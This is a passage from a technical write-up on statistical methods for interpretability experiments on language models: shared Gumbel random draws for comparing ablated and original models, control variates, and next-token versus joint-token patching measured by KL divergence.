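Ablating all 180 rejected features together takes less compute. If the behaviour doesn't change, they probably have little combined effect, although opposing effects could cancel out. If it does change, the cause could be a missed feature or general damage to the model.

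### Reusing the random draws

Two runs of the same model differ by luck, and a comparison between conditions becomes more precise if both have the same luck. One way to arrange this is the Gumbel-max trick, which samples from the softmax distribution by adding a random number to every logit and picking the largest total:

$$y_t = \arg\max_v\,(z_{t,v} + u_{t,v})$$

Each $u_{t,v}$ is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution. Once the draws are fixed, the whole text is determined, so a researcher can store them and reuse them after changing the prompt or the model. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the prompt. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, change the model's internals. They also infer draws that could have produced an existing text, then reuse them to show how that text might have read after the intervention. In their tests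 on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, interventions aimed at one property, such as gender, also altered unrelated completions.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, measured how many samples this saves when comparing two models. If $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the scores in the two conditions, then

$$\text{Var}(R_a - R_b) = \text{Var}(R_a) + \text{Var}(R_b) - 2\,\text{Cov}(R_a, R_b)$$

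Sharing the draws leaves each model's average score unchanged but can make the covariance positive. On computer science questions from MMLU, comparing the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 to the same precision took 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for more similar models, but there was almost none for very different ones.

Ablation studies are a natural use of shared random numbers, because an ablated model is often very similar to the original. For rates of 20% and 30%, the best possible pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 0.37 to 0.09, and the number of completions needed per condition from 290 to 71. Long reasoning traces will probably benefit less, because after the first token that differs, the same random numbers apply to different probabilities, and the two texts may soon have little in common.

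Sharing the draws isn't guaranteed to reduce the variance, even for short texts. *Cord* (2026), which concerns a different kind of language model, proves that sharing never increases the variance when both conditions are settings picked at random from the same distribution. For a fixed pair, such as a normal and an ablated model, the covariance could be negative, and sharing would then increase the variance. Other ways of pairing draws may work better than the Gumbel-max trick. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) trains a pairing for a particular outcome score and reports lower variance in small simulations.

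Besides making estimates more precise, sharing draws changes the expected value of some measures. Suppose two models give the preferred one of two answers 20% and 30% of the time. With independent draws, the better model wins 24% of comparisons and loses 14%. With shared Gumbel draws, it wins 10% and never loses. The difference between wins and losses is 10 points either way, but the win rate falls from 24% to 10%. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that this effect can change the ranking when there are more than two models.

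A proxy can reduce the number of samples needed if it is used as a control variate, a quantity measured in every sample whose true average is already known. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, give the general rule that a control variate with the right weight multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is its correlation with the outcome. For example, whether a continuation's first token is "Wait" could be a control variate, because one forward pass gives the exact probability of that token. If its correlation with a changed answer is 0.5, correcting for how often "Wait" came first in the samples would reduce the number needed by a quarter. A poorly chosen weight can increase the variance instead. In the paper's task, a popular control variate with a fixed weight increased the standard deviation from 0.16 to 2.54.

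### Next-token and joint-token patching

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes a middle course between scoring one token and sampling whole responses. Most circuit studies use tasks with a one-token answer, but the sum of two long numbers takes several. Let $P$ be the model's normal distribution and $Q$ its distribution after a patch. *Next-token patching* follows the expected answer $y^*$ and adds up the divergences between the two models' predictions at each step:

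$$D_{\text{next}} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,P(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\,\big]$$

*Joint-token patching* compares the distributions over complete texts. Since next-token probabilities multiply, the log ratio of two text probabilities is a sum of next-token log ratios. Averaging this sum over texts drawn from $P$ gives the chain rule:

$$D_{\text{joint}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,P(y \mid x)\,\|\,Q(y \mid x)\,\big] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big]\Big]$$

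Both formulas sum the same kind of term. Next-token patching evaluates it along one supplied text, while joint-token patching averages it over the texts the unpatched model would generate.

Measuring a patch's effect on a single text can miss the effect or overstate it. Suppose the model opens with "First" 90% of the time and "Alternatively" 10% of the time, and a patch changes only what follows "Alternatively", by a divergence of 2. $D_{\text{joint}}$ is then 0.2. $D_{\text{next}}$ is 0 if the supplied text begins with "First" and 2, ten times $D_{\text{joint}}$, if it begins with "Alternatively".

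Sun used next-token patching to find circuits for addition in Gemma 2 2B, with a separate circuit for each of the 64 combinations of operand lengths from one to eight digits. A correct sum can be written in only one way, so a fixed text is a sensible choice when the model is usually right. But Gemma's accuracy falls steeply on some longer sums, where its own answers diverge from the text Sun uses to measure it. For chain-of-thought answers, which have no single correct wording, Sun used a response sampled from the model, which is realistic but only one of many the model could have given.

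Researchers cannot compute the joint divergence exactly for long texts, but they can estimate it by sampling. The simplest estimator draws texts from $P$ and averages the log ratio of their probabilities. Amini and colleagues instead add up the exact next-token divergences along each sampled text, which accounts for every token the model could have drawn at each step. They compared GPT-2 before and after training it to write positive film reviews. Both estimators gave a divergence of 6.76, but with one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple estimator and 0.11 for theirs. Their estimator would therefore need about half as many samples for the same precision.

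Amini and colleagues present a proof that their estimator never has the higher variance. This result holds for each step separately, but not always for the sum. In a made-up case with two equally likely texts, log ratios of 0.22 and 0.82 can correspond to summed divergences of 0.02 and 1.02, which have the same average but a wider spread. In their experiments, however, the new estimator was consistently more stable.

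The sampled texts come from the unpatched model, so the same set can be used for every component. Researchers would generate perhaps 50 texts and use attribution to estimate the effect of each patch along all of them. Plain attribution fails at the normal activations because $P$ and $Q$ are identical there, which makes the gradient of the divergence zero. Integrated gradients, which Sun uses with five steps, avoid this problem.

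A small joint divergence would guard against the false negatives of an ordinary proxy. By Pinsker's inequality, a patch cannot change the rate of any yes-or-no behaviour by more than $\sqrt{D_{\text{joint}}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 rules out changes of more than 10 percentage points in refusals, list endings, backtracking or anything else that a finished text either has or lacks. The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 2, as it easily can in long texts. A large divergence may also reflect only different wording, so measuring divergence can't replace counting the behaviour.

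The average divergence per token is also misleading for long texts. The pruned reasoning model left 42.5% of its traces unfinished. If the original model always finished, the joint divergence between the two must be at least 0.55. Averaged over a 5,000-token solution, that is about 0.0001 per token, which would look negligible.
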